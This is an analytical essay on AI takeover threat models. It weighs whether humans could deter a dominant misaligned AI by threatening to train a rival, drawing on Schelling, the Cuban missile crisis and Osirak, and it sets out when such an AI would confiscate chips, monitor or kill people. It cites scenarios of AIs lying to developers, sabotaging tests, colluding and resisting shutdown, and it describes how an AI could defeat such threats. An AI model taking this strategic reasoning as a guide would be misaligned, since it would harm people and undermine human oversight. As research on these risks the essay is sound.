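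Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain an advantage that ends the conflict quickly. If one AI can win quickly, it is unlikely to worry about a rival that starts late, so humans gain little by threatening to build one. If it can't, the threat is stronger, but carrying it out may start the kind of war that Christiano fears. Outcomes short of extinction could also be bad. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people, though it rates literal extinction as unlikely.

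### Whether a second attempt at alignment would go better

People who have just failed to align one AI would start on the next with much the same methods. *AI 2027* has two examples, both in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain builds a new model, Safer-1, which is also misaligned because most of its training environment is the same as before. DeepCent suspects that its own model has Agent-4's problem but is afraid of falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly. The method fails.

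Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why OpenBrain's later attempts succeed. The company accepts a less capable system. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans and see exactly how it is misaligned. OpenBrain also adds dozens of outside alignment researchers to the ten or so it had, and later hundreds more. They train many models, find the faults in each, and arrive at a training method that works for Safer-2.

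Researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions. The copies can't agree on a story, so their lies contradict each other. From the contradictions, the researchers learn that Agent-4 has worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models and has been hiding the method. They also use Agent-4's earlier lies to train a lie detector.

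OpenBrain spends about three months on all this and loses its lead over DeepCent. The process also depends on Agent-4 staying in the data center while people interrogate it. OpenBrain even has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, because people could hardly keep up without such help. Kokotajlo now considers it a flaw in this ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. People facing a dominant AI would have evidence that their methods had failed, but they might not be able to question the AI or spend months building a replacement. A weaker, more transparent rival would be easier to check but less of a threat.

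The 2026 scenario points out that having several separate projects would raise the chance that at least one produces an aligned AI. If each of three projects independently had a 20% chance of doing so, there would be a 49% chance of at least one aligned AI and a 99% chance of at least one misaligned one. The real chance of an aligned AI would probably be lower, because companies that share methods and staff would tend to fail together.

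Humans would also have to know which project had succeeded. In the 2026 scenario, the American and Chinese governments draw different conclusions from the same test results. Most Chinese experts, whom Deep-1 is subtly misleading, lean toward thinking that Agent-4 is better aligned than Elara-3.

### Whom a misaligned rival would choose as an ally

A misaligned rival would have to consider whose promises it could check. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that an AI able to align another superintelligence to a list of rules could also align one to a treaty. Two AIs with this ability could build a treaty enforcer together and inspect each other's work. Humans could not inspect it, which is why the governments in both scenarios accept Consensus-1, an enforcer that does not do what they think it does.

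In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen objects that the scenario makes this kind of cooperation too easy. By 2028 Agent-5 is far ahead of DeepCent-2, so the weaker AI might not be able to tell whether the stronger one was cheating while they designed their successor. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for any car. DeepCent-2 might demand so much compensation for the risk of being cheated that Agent-5 would refuse.

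Merging their goals could be harder still. A model's values are spread through its whole architecture, and there may be no practical way to transfer them to a new system. Gatlen guesses there is about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its own values accurately. During that time, the AIs' human overseers might become suspicious, or another developer might produce a stronger system.

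Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose that a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 10%. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance would double each AI's chance of surviving. But no stronger party exists to make sure that the loser deletes itself, so the commitment problem remains.

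These objections are most convincing against the race ending, where the gap between the AIs is widest. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs are closer in ability. Even they are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will honor the deal, but they can accept the deal as long as they prefer its risks to those of a war. Agent-4 and Deep-1 also cooperate at first without an enforcer, because each needs the other.

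There is some evidence that AIs can organize themselves, but it comes from a much easier case than a settlement between rivals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board and used it to divide up large joint projects. These agents had the same developer and much the same goal, a passing score on their tests, so their success is weak evidence about whether AIs from competing developers could trust each other with the future.

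Human promises are in some ways more credible than those of a misaligned AI. People can write contracts that courts will enforce, and some governments have long records of paying what they owe. A potential partner has good reason to doubt an AI that is breaking the law and lying to its developers. A plot among several AIs also fails if one of them reveals it to humans in return for a reward, but the humans have to believe the informer. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats, advised by an aligned AI, warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and propose tests to prove it. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, and when they run the tests, DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged them.

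An AI may do better to share with humans than with another AI whose goals resemble its own. If both AIs want as much of space as possible, they are competing for it, and either might find it easier to share with people who mainly want to keep Earth. Agent-4 and Deep-1 become allies because both expect to end up powerless if the United States wins, not because they want the same future.

How much humans would have to offer depends on how quickly the rival AI stops wanting more resources. A small group of people might be able to recruit an AI that would be nearly satisfied with a modest budget and protection from shutdown. If the AI wants most of the resources in space, humans seem unlikely to offer that much, and it is hard to see how they could guarantee it if they did.

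Two AIs of similar strength might both bid for human support while they still run on chips, power and factories that people control, as Agent-4 and the United States both bid for the support of undecided countries. Robots would erode people's bargaining power. By late 2029 in the race ending, one of the few things people can still sell to the robot economy is old equipment collected for scrap.

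## The Cuban missile crisis and threats that leave something to chance

If people threatened to build a misaligned rival, a dominant AI could safely refuse their demands, because they would have little reason to carry out the threat once it had failed. American planners had the same problem in the late 1950s, when they threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with a nuclear war that would also have destroyed American cities.

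Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. The first would be the most convincing, but people who can start a training run can usually also stop it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a sane person could carry out a threat to start a process that might end in disaster and that they can't fully control. For example, two people are in a rowing boat, and one wants the other to row. If he threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, the other won't believe him. But he can rock the boat until the other picks up the oars, with a small chance that they both drown.

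Some of that chance has to be outside the control of the person making the threat. If he says only that he *may* tip the boat over, he admits that the choice is still his, and the other person can guess that he would rather not drown. Schelling pictures the brink of war as a curved slope, rather than a cliff edge where a person can decide whether to jump. Someone on the slope may slip against his will and pull down anyone roped to him, and nobody knows quite how likely that is.

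Threats that leave something to chance are especially useful for making an opponent do something. A threatener can often deter an opponent by preparing the punishment and waiting, but forcing it to act usually means starting the punishment and continuing until it complies. It makes no sense for a threatener to start a disaster that is certain to hurt both sides, but it might start a process with a 1% risk of shared disaster each week. Humans could say that they will train a rival AI if the dominant AI attacks, or they could start training one now and offer to stop when the dominant AI gives up, say, its control of the chip factories.

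Schelling thought that governments introduce plenty of chance without intending to. A decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, and what an officer does with delegated authority. A project to train a rival AI would introduce more chance, because the rival might escape its developers, a thief might copy its parameters, or one company might deploy it without waiting for the others.

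### October 1962

Two years after Schelling's book came out, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22, 1962. The blockade could not remove the missiles that had already arrived, but it brought American and Soviet crews close together, where a small incident might start a war. Kennedy could also tighten or relax it as the Soviets responded. On October 28 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had combined the threat with a public assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private concession, a promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

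The worst day was October 27. A Soviet missile crew, acting without an order from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Another U-2, flying from Alaska, strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters from both sides took off. Khrushchev complained in a letter the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the second plane for a nuclear bomber.

On the same day, American ships were dropping small signaling charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University, describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the Soviet submarines, which carried nuclear torpedoes. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* (2022) reports that American tactics blinded and disoriented B-59's commander, Valentin Savitsky, who panicked and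 came close to launching his nuclear torpedo. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a 2002 press report, credits another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, with preventing the launch. Most of the evidence is what participants remembered decades later. Arkhipov spoke about the incident at a conference in 1997, but the National Security Archive finds that his account only implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have fired.

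Historians disagree about how much of this danger anyone intended. Kennedy chose the blockade knowing it might lead to war, but he then spent much of the crisis trying to limit the risk, and he did not retaliate for the lost U-2. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, argue that both sides lost control of the risk. In their model, the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60%, but that figure depends on their assumptions about what each side stood to gain and lose, which they drew from histories of the crisis. By contrast, RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's doubts about whether great wars start inadvertently at all. If they rarely do, a threat that relies on losing control is weaker than Schelling supposed. Schelling used the crisis in a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), but said he meant his historical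 examples only as illustrations.

The submarines also show that a risk can exist without giving anyone leverage. The American Navy did not know that they carried nuclear torpedoes, so the torpedoes could not have made Kennedy more willing to compromise. People hurrying to train a rival AI would probably also run risks that neither they nor the dominant AI had noticed, and those risks would give them no leverage.

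### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose that a side which stands firm faces a probability r of disaster and otherwise gets its way. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r) × win + r × disaster. This is better than conceding as long as

r < (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the largest chance of disaster a party will accept to get its way. Ellsberg compared expected values of this kind in his 1959 lectures, one of which became *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

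In an invented example, a dominant AI holds 90. Humans are training a misaligned rival and will stop if the AI gives them 5. If the rival escapes, the AI will be left with 40 and humans with nothing. The table shows the critical risk for the AI, for humans who place a low value on what they already have, and for humans who place a high value on it.

| Side | If it wins | If it concedes | After a disaster | Critical risk |
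|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant AI | 90 | 85 | 40 | 10% |
| Humans who value what they have at 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 33% |
| Humans who value what they have at 100 | 105 | 100 | 0 | 4.8% |

The threat can work for humans who value what they have at 10, because they will accept any risk up to 33%, while the AI will concede to avoid any risk above 10%. At Schelling's risk of 1% a week, the humans would be willing to hold out for about 40 weeks and the AI for about 10. If the AI knows this, it does best to concede at once.

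Humans who value what they have at 100 would hold out for only four weeks, so the AI could wait for them to give up. Any risk large enough to make the AI concede is too large for them to accept. In this example, the threat stops working if people value what they have at 45 or more, which is at least nine times what they hope to gain. People who are alive and fairly comfortable probably value that at much more than nine times a small improvement in their terms. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (Carlson and Dacey, 2008) finds that, more generally, this dependence varies with the value of the status quo relative to the other payoffs.

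The calculation assumes that each side knows how much risk the other will accept. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) instead models a crisis in which two states that can destroy each other are unsure of each other's resolve and take turns deciding whether to raise the risk or back down. The less resolute state sometimes wins, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. So people with a lot to lose might succeed by bluffing. But an AI that has read years of their messages may judge their resolve better than they can judge the AI's.

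The AI could also prepare for the disaster, for instance by spreading copies of itself across more data centers. If this let it keep 65 instead of 40, its critical risk would double to 20%, and humans would have to create twice as much danger to move it. If it could keep 75, its critical risk would reach 33%, and the threat would fail even if humans had little to lose. Powell (2003) found a similar problem with national missile defense. Such a defense would make a weaker nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down, but unless it was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the country it protected.

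### How training a rival differs from a blockade

The threats Schelling describes depend on a danger that grows gradually. He imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat works because each increase in speed makes a crash a little more likely. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to skid at 60, the driver would have no reason to reach 60, and the hitchhiker would know it.

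People can train a rival AI gradually, adding chips a few at a time, pausing and saving their progress, but the danger might arrive all at once, when the model passes some threshold of ability. If neither side knows where the threshold is, every further day of training adds a little risk, and the threat can work as Schelling describes. But a dominant AI might be able to predict the threshold when people can't. It could then ignore the early part of the run, even though people were frightened and believed the AI was too.

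The risk is easier to raise than to lower. A navy can sail home, but a paused training run leaves behind saved parameters and staff who know how to continue. To lower the risk, people would have to delete every copy of the parameters and convince the dominant AI that they had done so. If people took chips from the dominant AI to train the rival, they would also weaken it at once, so it would have a reason to resist even if it thought the rival would fail. Conventional forces have a similar double effect in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of nuclear crises, where they change both who would win a conventional fight and how likely it is to become a nuclear war.

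A threatener may not be able to end the danger as soon as the other side complies. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the American Navy forced another Soviet submarine to the surface on October 31, 1962, three days after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw, and still did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Schelling accounts for this with a, the fraction of the threatened risk r that remains even if the opponent complies. The threat is worth making only if r is above the opponent's critical risk and a × r is below the threatener's own.

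That second condition helps people who have a lot to lose. Suppose people who value what they have at 100 threaten a 13% risk, which an immediate concession would cut to 3%. The AI narrowly prefers to concede, even though some danger would remain, and a 3% risk is within the people's limit of 4.8%. But if the AI refuses, they will want to stop training rather than run the other 10%. The AI can predict this, so the threat works only if they have made it impossible to stop.

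Schelling imagines a device for that purpose, a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on the wrong number. Nobody can switch it off until the opponent complies. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a more extreme device, a doomsday machine whose computer destroys all life on Earth if an enemy crosses a stated line. Disaster is certain, but only after a violation, so the machine is suited to deterring an attack. Schelling's box can force a concession because it creates a small risk of war each day from the start. Kahn thought the doomsday machine would be frightening, persuasive and cheap, but rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people.

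An automatic training run might serve as such a device, but it would need electricity, working chips and probably repairs for months. A dominant AI would have that time to break the run or change what the run was training, and people would be unable to correct the run if they had no way to stop it.

Once the rival is finished, people can no longer offer to withdraw it. It has its own goals, can copy itself, and may prefer to settle with the dominant AI, as in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Khrushchev could ship his missiles home because the Soviet Union controlled them. Human leverage may therefore be greatest just before training succeeds and disappear soon afterwards.

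The dominant AI may also be able to remove the danger by force. Neither superpower had that option in 1962, because neither could count on destroying all of the other's nuclear weapons before some were launched in return. Suppose the AI could destroy the training project but would lose 3 by doing so. It would keep 87, which is more than the 85 it would have after conceding, so it would never concede. It would strike as soon as the risk of waiting passed 6%.

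An unreliable strike is much less attractive to the AI. If it had a 10% chance of failing and bringing on the disaster, it would be worth 82, and conceding would again be better. People would need a project that could survive an attack, which Iraq did not have at Osirak in 1981.

### Risking other people's lives

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that brinkmanship really does leave catastrophe to chance. Such threats work only if they carry some danger, so anyone who makes them often enough should expect one to go wrong. The people exposed to that danger also have no say in it. Two governments put much of the world at risk in 1962, and a few people training a misaligned rival AI could put everyone at risk.

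One reply is that submission may kill people too. Suppose people who value what they have at 100 would face a 10% chance of losing everything if they submitted to the dominant AI. Submission is then worth only 90 to them. If winning would remove that danger, their critical risk rises from 4.8% to about 14%, which is above the AI's 10%, so the threat can work after all.

But this depends on what they demand. If the AI gives them 5 more but can still kill them later, winning is worth 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, and their critical risk is 4.8% again. The danger of submission justifies taking a risk to obtain safety, such as control over the machines the AI would need for an attack, but not taking the same risk for a larger share of resources. It also doesn't give a government or a company the right to choose the risk for everyone else, including people who would rather submit.

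## Soares's argument that an AI would remove the people who could build its rival

The danger of submitting to a dominant AI depends on what it would do to people who could still train a rival. Nate Soares expects an AI that is indifferent to people to get rid of them, partly because they might build a rival. He made this argument in 2023, in one paragraph and a footnote of *But why would the AI kill us?*. Readers raised most of the important objections in the comments.

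The post begins with resources. Soares quotes an older line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an AI doesn't have to hate you, because "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals hold energy that an AI could burn, and Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Soares then gives another reason, which he thinks would be enough even without the first. It treats people as a danger instead of as fuel, and it has five steps:

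1. People who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can build another if the first leaves them alone.
2. People could not defeat the first superintelligence themselves, but the next one they build might be a problem for it.
3. To be safe without removing people, the first would have to make all its infrastructure robust to whatever they build, or watch them closely enough to stop every attempt.
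4. Removing people is easier than doing either.
5. The AI does not care about people at all, so it has no reason to hold back.

Soares put the last condition at the top of the post after a debate in the comments about how likely it is to hold. He thinks it is likely, but he doesn't argue for that in the post.

In another footnote, Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He then corrects himself and says it would act before that, to keep people from creating other AIs. People would be fairly safe from an AI that wanted only their atoms as long as their work was worth more, but an AI that feared a rival could be a danger to them while they were still useful.

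Soares didn't claim that any of this was new. He and his colleagues have kept making the wider case that AI is an extinction threat, including in MIRI's introduction *The Problem* (2025) and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument about rivals does not establish that everyone would die, because an AI could stop people from building a rival and leave most of them alive.

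### What people could still build

People who built one superintelligence might not be able to build another, because they would have to work without the AI systems that helped build the first. They could probably still train something like today's models, but Soares's argument depends on the AI fearing what they build.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doubted that an AI would remove people to stop them from building a rival, arguing that a superintelligence is much better than people at building superintelligences and so should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. Another commenter replied that an AI can have both problems at once. The first commenter then said that people would still matter if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the first AI's level, because a latecomer could catch up. Without such a ceiling, the commenter thought, a human-built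 rival could matter only before the AI became completely dominant.

Another objection was that the post assumes a single AI in charge of the world. If several AIs with different goals already shared power, one more would add less to the dangers each one faced. Each would also prefer to leave the work of dealing with people to the others. Someone replied that the AIs could agree on how to divide everything and leave humans out of the negotiations, much as the AIs do in *AI 2027*.

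### Four ways to stop people from building a rival

Soares compares removing people with two alternatives, robust infrastructure and constant monitoring. An AI could also accept a promise not to build a rival, or take away the equipment people would need to build one. The table compares four of these options. Its entries are judgments and assume an AI that can win a war but still has something to lose.

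| Option | Cost to the AI | Remaining risk of a rival | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust a promise | Almost nothing, apart from what it concedes | Large, if small training runs are easy to hide | They keep their capacity and their leverage |
| Monitor everyone | Very high at first, and small once it has plenty of power and robots | Whatever the monitoring misses | They lose their privacy and their leverage |
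| Take the chips and close the laboratories | A fight with governments and owners | Hidden chips, saved models and people who remember how to use them | They lose their leverage, but most could survive |
| Kill everyone | A bigger fight, and the loss of human workers and allies | Almost none after it succeeds | They die |

Taking the chips looks attractive to the AI because few companies make or own them. An AI that seized the large data centers and closed a few factories would remove most of humanity's ability to build a rival. It would also gain the chips for its own use.

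One commenter on Soares's post broadened this point, arguing that destroying all human technology would be easier than killing everyone, and that eight billion people living like cavemen would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, because they depend on global supply chains. But an AI worried about a rival would not need to destroy farms, hospitals or water pumps, because they can't be used to train a model.

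Confiscation would leave some risk, because an AI might miss the few chips that a small training run needs. Whether it would then kill people depends on how much safer that would make it. If there were a 1% chance that people would build a rival from what is left, and the AI would lose half of what it has if they did, killing everyone would save it at most 0.5% of its holdings on average. If people still did work for it worth 1% of its holdings, it would do better to stop at confiscation. If the chance of a rival were 10%, killing everyone would save up to 5%, and the AI might do it.

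Soares's argument therefore supports the claim that an AI would disempower people much more directly than the claim that it would kill them. If his first four steps are right, the AI wants to end people's ability to build a rival, which it could do by killing them or by taking their equipment. To show that it would kill them, he also needs to show that killing people is easier for the AI than keeping them powerless, or that leaving them alive would be too dangerous for it.

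An AI that only wanted to take humanity's chips might still end up killing a great many people to get them, because governments would probably not give up their data centers peacefully, and several of them have nuclear weapons. Even if it didn't, people who had lost their chips would have little leverage left to make the AI keep any promise about how it would treat them.

### How cheaply a powerful AI could spare people

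Paul Christiano replied to Soares with rough numbers. He guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

Another participant in the thread on *But why would the AI kill us?* answered the footnote on monitoring by saying that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and that they could also run people's habitat. The police would use little energy compared with human bodies, and they wouldn't need special technology because the AI would have the same robots and defenses everywhere else.

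Whether an AI could easily spare the energy to monitor everyone depends on when it does so. If each person needed one H100 chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts, monitoring eight billion people would take about 11 terawatts, roughly three times the world's average electricity output today. An AI that had just won a war on Earth could not come close to supplying that much. For an AI that collected all of the Sun's light, 11 terawatts would be about 0.03 trillionths of its supply, well below Christiano's trillionth. A weaker AI could avoid most of this energy use by watching data centers instead of people, but it would have to be sure that it had found them all.

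If sparing people would take that small a share of an AI's resources, a very small preference could decide what happens to them. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. An AI might care slightly about the civilization that made it, but it might also dislike that civilization slightly, and the dislike would matter just as much.

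Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans. He doubted this would save anyone, because the AI might prefer an improved imitation. People who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI could redesign people in the same way, and he would not count that as survival.

This disagreement is about the fifth step, and it matters only when the AI expects to lose little to a human-built rival. A weak preference for leaving people alone can outweigh an expected loss of a billionth of the AI's wealth, but only a strong one would outweigh an expected loss of 5%.

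### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in 2025 that, if misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes the notes containing these estimates as low-effort and very speculative.

Greenblatt divides the deaths among three causes. The largest is industrial expansion, in which an AI builds so fast that it might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. He gives this a 15% chance of killing everyone and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that they effectively die, which he thinks has about a 4% chance of causing extinction. The remaining deaths come from the takeover itself and from earlier failed attempts. If industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects these to kill about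 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Soares's argument about rivals belongs to this last cause, because Greenblatt counts killings that help an AI keep power as part of it. By Greenblatt's estimates, an AI's fear of people adds relatively little to the risk of extinction, but violence around the takeover kills nearly as many people as industrial expansion does.

The causes also differ in how much a little kindness would help. Keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and Greenblatt thinks that delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from their training, or from a trade with someone else who cares about humans, such as aliens they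 meet later. One reader of the notes thought the chance was no more than 10–15%, because training an AI to care about people in a way that survives superintelligence would require alignment to go mostly right. The reader also doubted that many aliens would be sad about humans in particular.

A small motive to spare people would protect them much less during a takeover. If releasing a virus would raise an AI's chance of winning by several percentage points, the AI would give up a great deal by not releasing it. Greenblatt thinks only a strong motive, such as having human survival as one of the AI's main aims, could greatly reduce deaths during a takeover.

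### Why an AI of middling power may be the most dangerous

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning otherwise. He adds that a takeover might not give an AI full control. People would then still threaten it at least slightly, and killing most of them might improve its odds of keeping power, slightly or significantly. Christiano also thinks killing people to win is especially plausible for a weak AI, which might have to carry out threats or might have no other way to be sure people were harmless.

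But an AI can also be too weak to attack. The table combines the two effects in an invented example. Each AI has 100 if nothing goes wrong, and loses all of it if an attack on humans fails or a rival succeeds.

| AI | Chance that an attack works | Chance of a ruinous rival if it leaves people alone | Value of attacking | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 20 | 70 |
| Middling | 90% | 20% | 90 | 80 |
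| Very strong | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99 | 99.99 |

The weak AI is in the most danger from a rival but would probably lose a war, so it stays at peace. The middling AI attacks, because it will probably win now and might lose to a rival later. For the very strong AI, attacking and staying at peace are worth almost the same, so even a slight preference for or against people would decide which it does.

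Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. The example supports this if the AI no longer needs people because it has become very powerful, since it would then have little to fear from them. But it would also have less reason to keep them alive. If it were completely indifferent to them, its factories might kill them without any conflict.

A middling AI probably still needs people, for instance to run power stations and chip factories. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people might also help an AI keep human allies for a while. So the AI might target only the people and equipment that could produce a rival. It could close the laboratories, take control of the data centers and leave everyone else at work. This would kill far fewer people than extermination, but humanity would still lose all its leverage.

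A middling AI is also the kind that people could most usefully threaten with a rival. A weak AI isn't dominant, and a very strong one won't concede much to avoid a risk of 0.01%. In the example, the middling AI would give up something to remove its 20% risk if it could trust the people making the offer, but otherwise that risk is its reason to attack. An AI that improves quickly might pass through this range in months, and people would have to reach an agreement with it in that time.

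### What a small, constant risk costs a patient AI

Soares says that living with the risk of a rival would be harder for an AI than removing people, but he doesn't estimate how much the AI would lose by accepting that risk. Saklakov's January 2026 model of an AI that humans might switch off provides a way to calculate this.

With the figures given earlier, a 1% risk of shutdown per step cuts the value of the AI's income from 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 to about 50. The AI in effect discounts each step twice, once for the delay and once for the chance of being shut down first. The risk at any one step is small, but a patient AI cares about income many steps ahead, and it has about a 50% chance of being shut down within 69 steps.

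Saklakov's 1% is the chance that humans shut the AI down. The paper doesn't treat it as the chance that a rival ruins the AI, and it leaves conflicts among several AIs to future work. The arithmetic would be the same for a rival, but the assumptions fit an off-switch better. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of peace | Value of confrontation before its cost | Most the AI would pay to confront humans |
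|---|---|---|---|
| Saklakov's figures | 50 | 99 | 49 |
| A rival would take only half of the AI's income | 75 | 99 | 24 |
| Confrontation removes only half of the risk | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| Confrontation works only 60% of the time | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| The risk is 0.1% per step | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| The AI values each step at 0.9 of the one before | 9.2 | 9 | Nothing |

The second row matters because the AI might settle with a rival instead of losing everything to it, as the AIs do in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds and permanently ends the threat. Both assumptions overstate the prospects of an AI that hasn't yet found every chip. Changing both the AI's loss to a rival and its odds of winning can reverse the result. An AI that would lose only half of its income to a rival, and that has a 60% chance of winning a confrontation, does better by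 staying at peace even if the confrontation costs it nothing.

An impatient AI has much less to gain from attacking humans. It puts little value on the distant steps at which a rival would probably appear. In Saklakov's model, it also gives up a step of income to confront humans. With a 1% risk, it would not attack if it valued each step less than about 0.91 times as much as the one before. Greenblatt also expects impatient AIs to care less about taking over and to be more willing to accept deals. Nobody knows how patient a future AI would be, or how long a "step" would be for it.

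In the model, the AI also has only two choices, confronting humans completely or leaving them alone. The options in between matter a lot when the threat is a rival AI. If an AI could cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step by watching the large data centers, peace would be worth 91 to it instead of 50, and it would give up at most 8 for a complete takeover. Humans could themselves offer to let the AI watch the data centers.

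Saklakov holds the odds of a successful attack constant, so the AI either attacks at once or never does. A real AI might grow stronger while it waited. If an attack would work 60% of the time now and 95% of the time next year, the AI might cooperate for a year and hide its plans. People would have more time, but no warning that they needed to use it.

Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if an AI loses nothing by confronting humans and both sides know this, because humans would try to shut it down first. People who could no longer shut the AI down might hurry to finish a rival instead. If that raised the risk from 1% to 2% per step, the value of peace to the AI would fall from 50 to about 34, giving it even more reason to strike before they finished.

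## Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor

A country has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but hasn't done so. Several governments have tried to use this as leverage. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would make nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

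*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, which recounts this episode, names three ways an unbuilt weapon can deter an attack: the attack may push the target into building the weapon, the target may build it later and use it in revenge, or the attacker may not be sure that it is still unbuilt. People who could train a rival AI might deter a dominant AI in any of these ways. But the ability to build a weapon also gives an enemy a reason to attack before the weapon exists, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981.

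### What Iraq had and what Israel feared

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France sold it a research reactor instead, which was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, still called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq's designers may not have been able to build one with so little. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

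| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the strike | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Part of this disagreement is about what Iraq could have done unnoticed. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium production to 10 kilograms a year, but that French technicians or international inspectors would probably detect it. Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to collect enough plutonium for one bomb. Iraq would also have used extra fuel, and Reiter argues that France would have noticed and stopped supplying it.

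Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not want to rely on that. He said after the raid that Saddam would have made "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. It had also kept inspectors out of the site for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed it.

Israel tried less drastic methods first. Its agents filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and in April 1979 they used explosives to damage the reactor's cores, which were still in France. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. These efforts delayed the reactor but didn't stop it.

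In 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel struck before Iraq started the reactor because, its government said, bombing a working one would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A dominant AI might face a similar deadline for attacking a rival AI, because a finished rival could copy itself to other machines.

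### When a preventive strike makes sense

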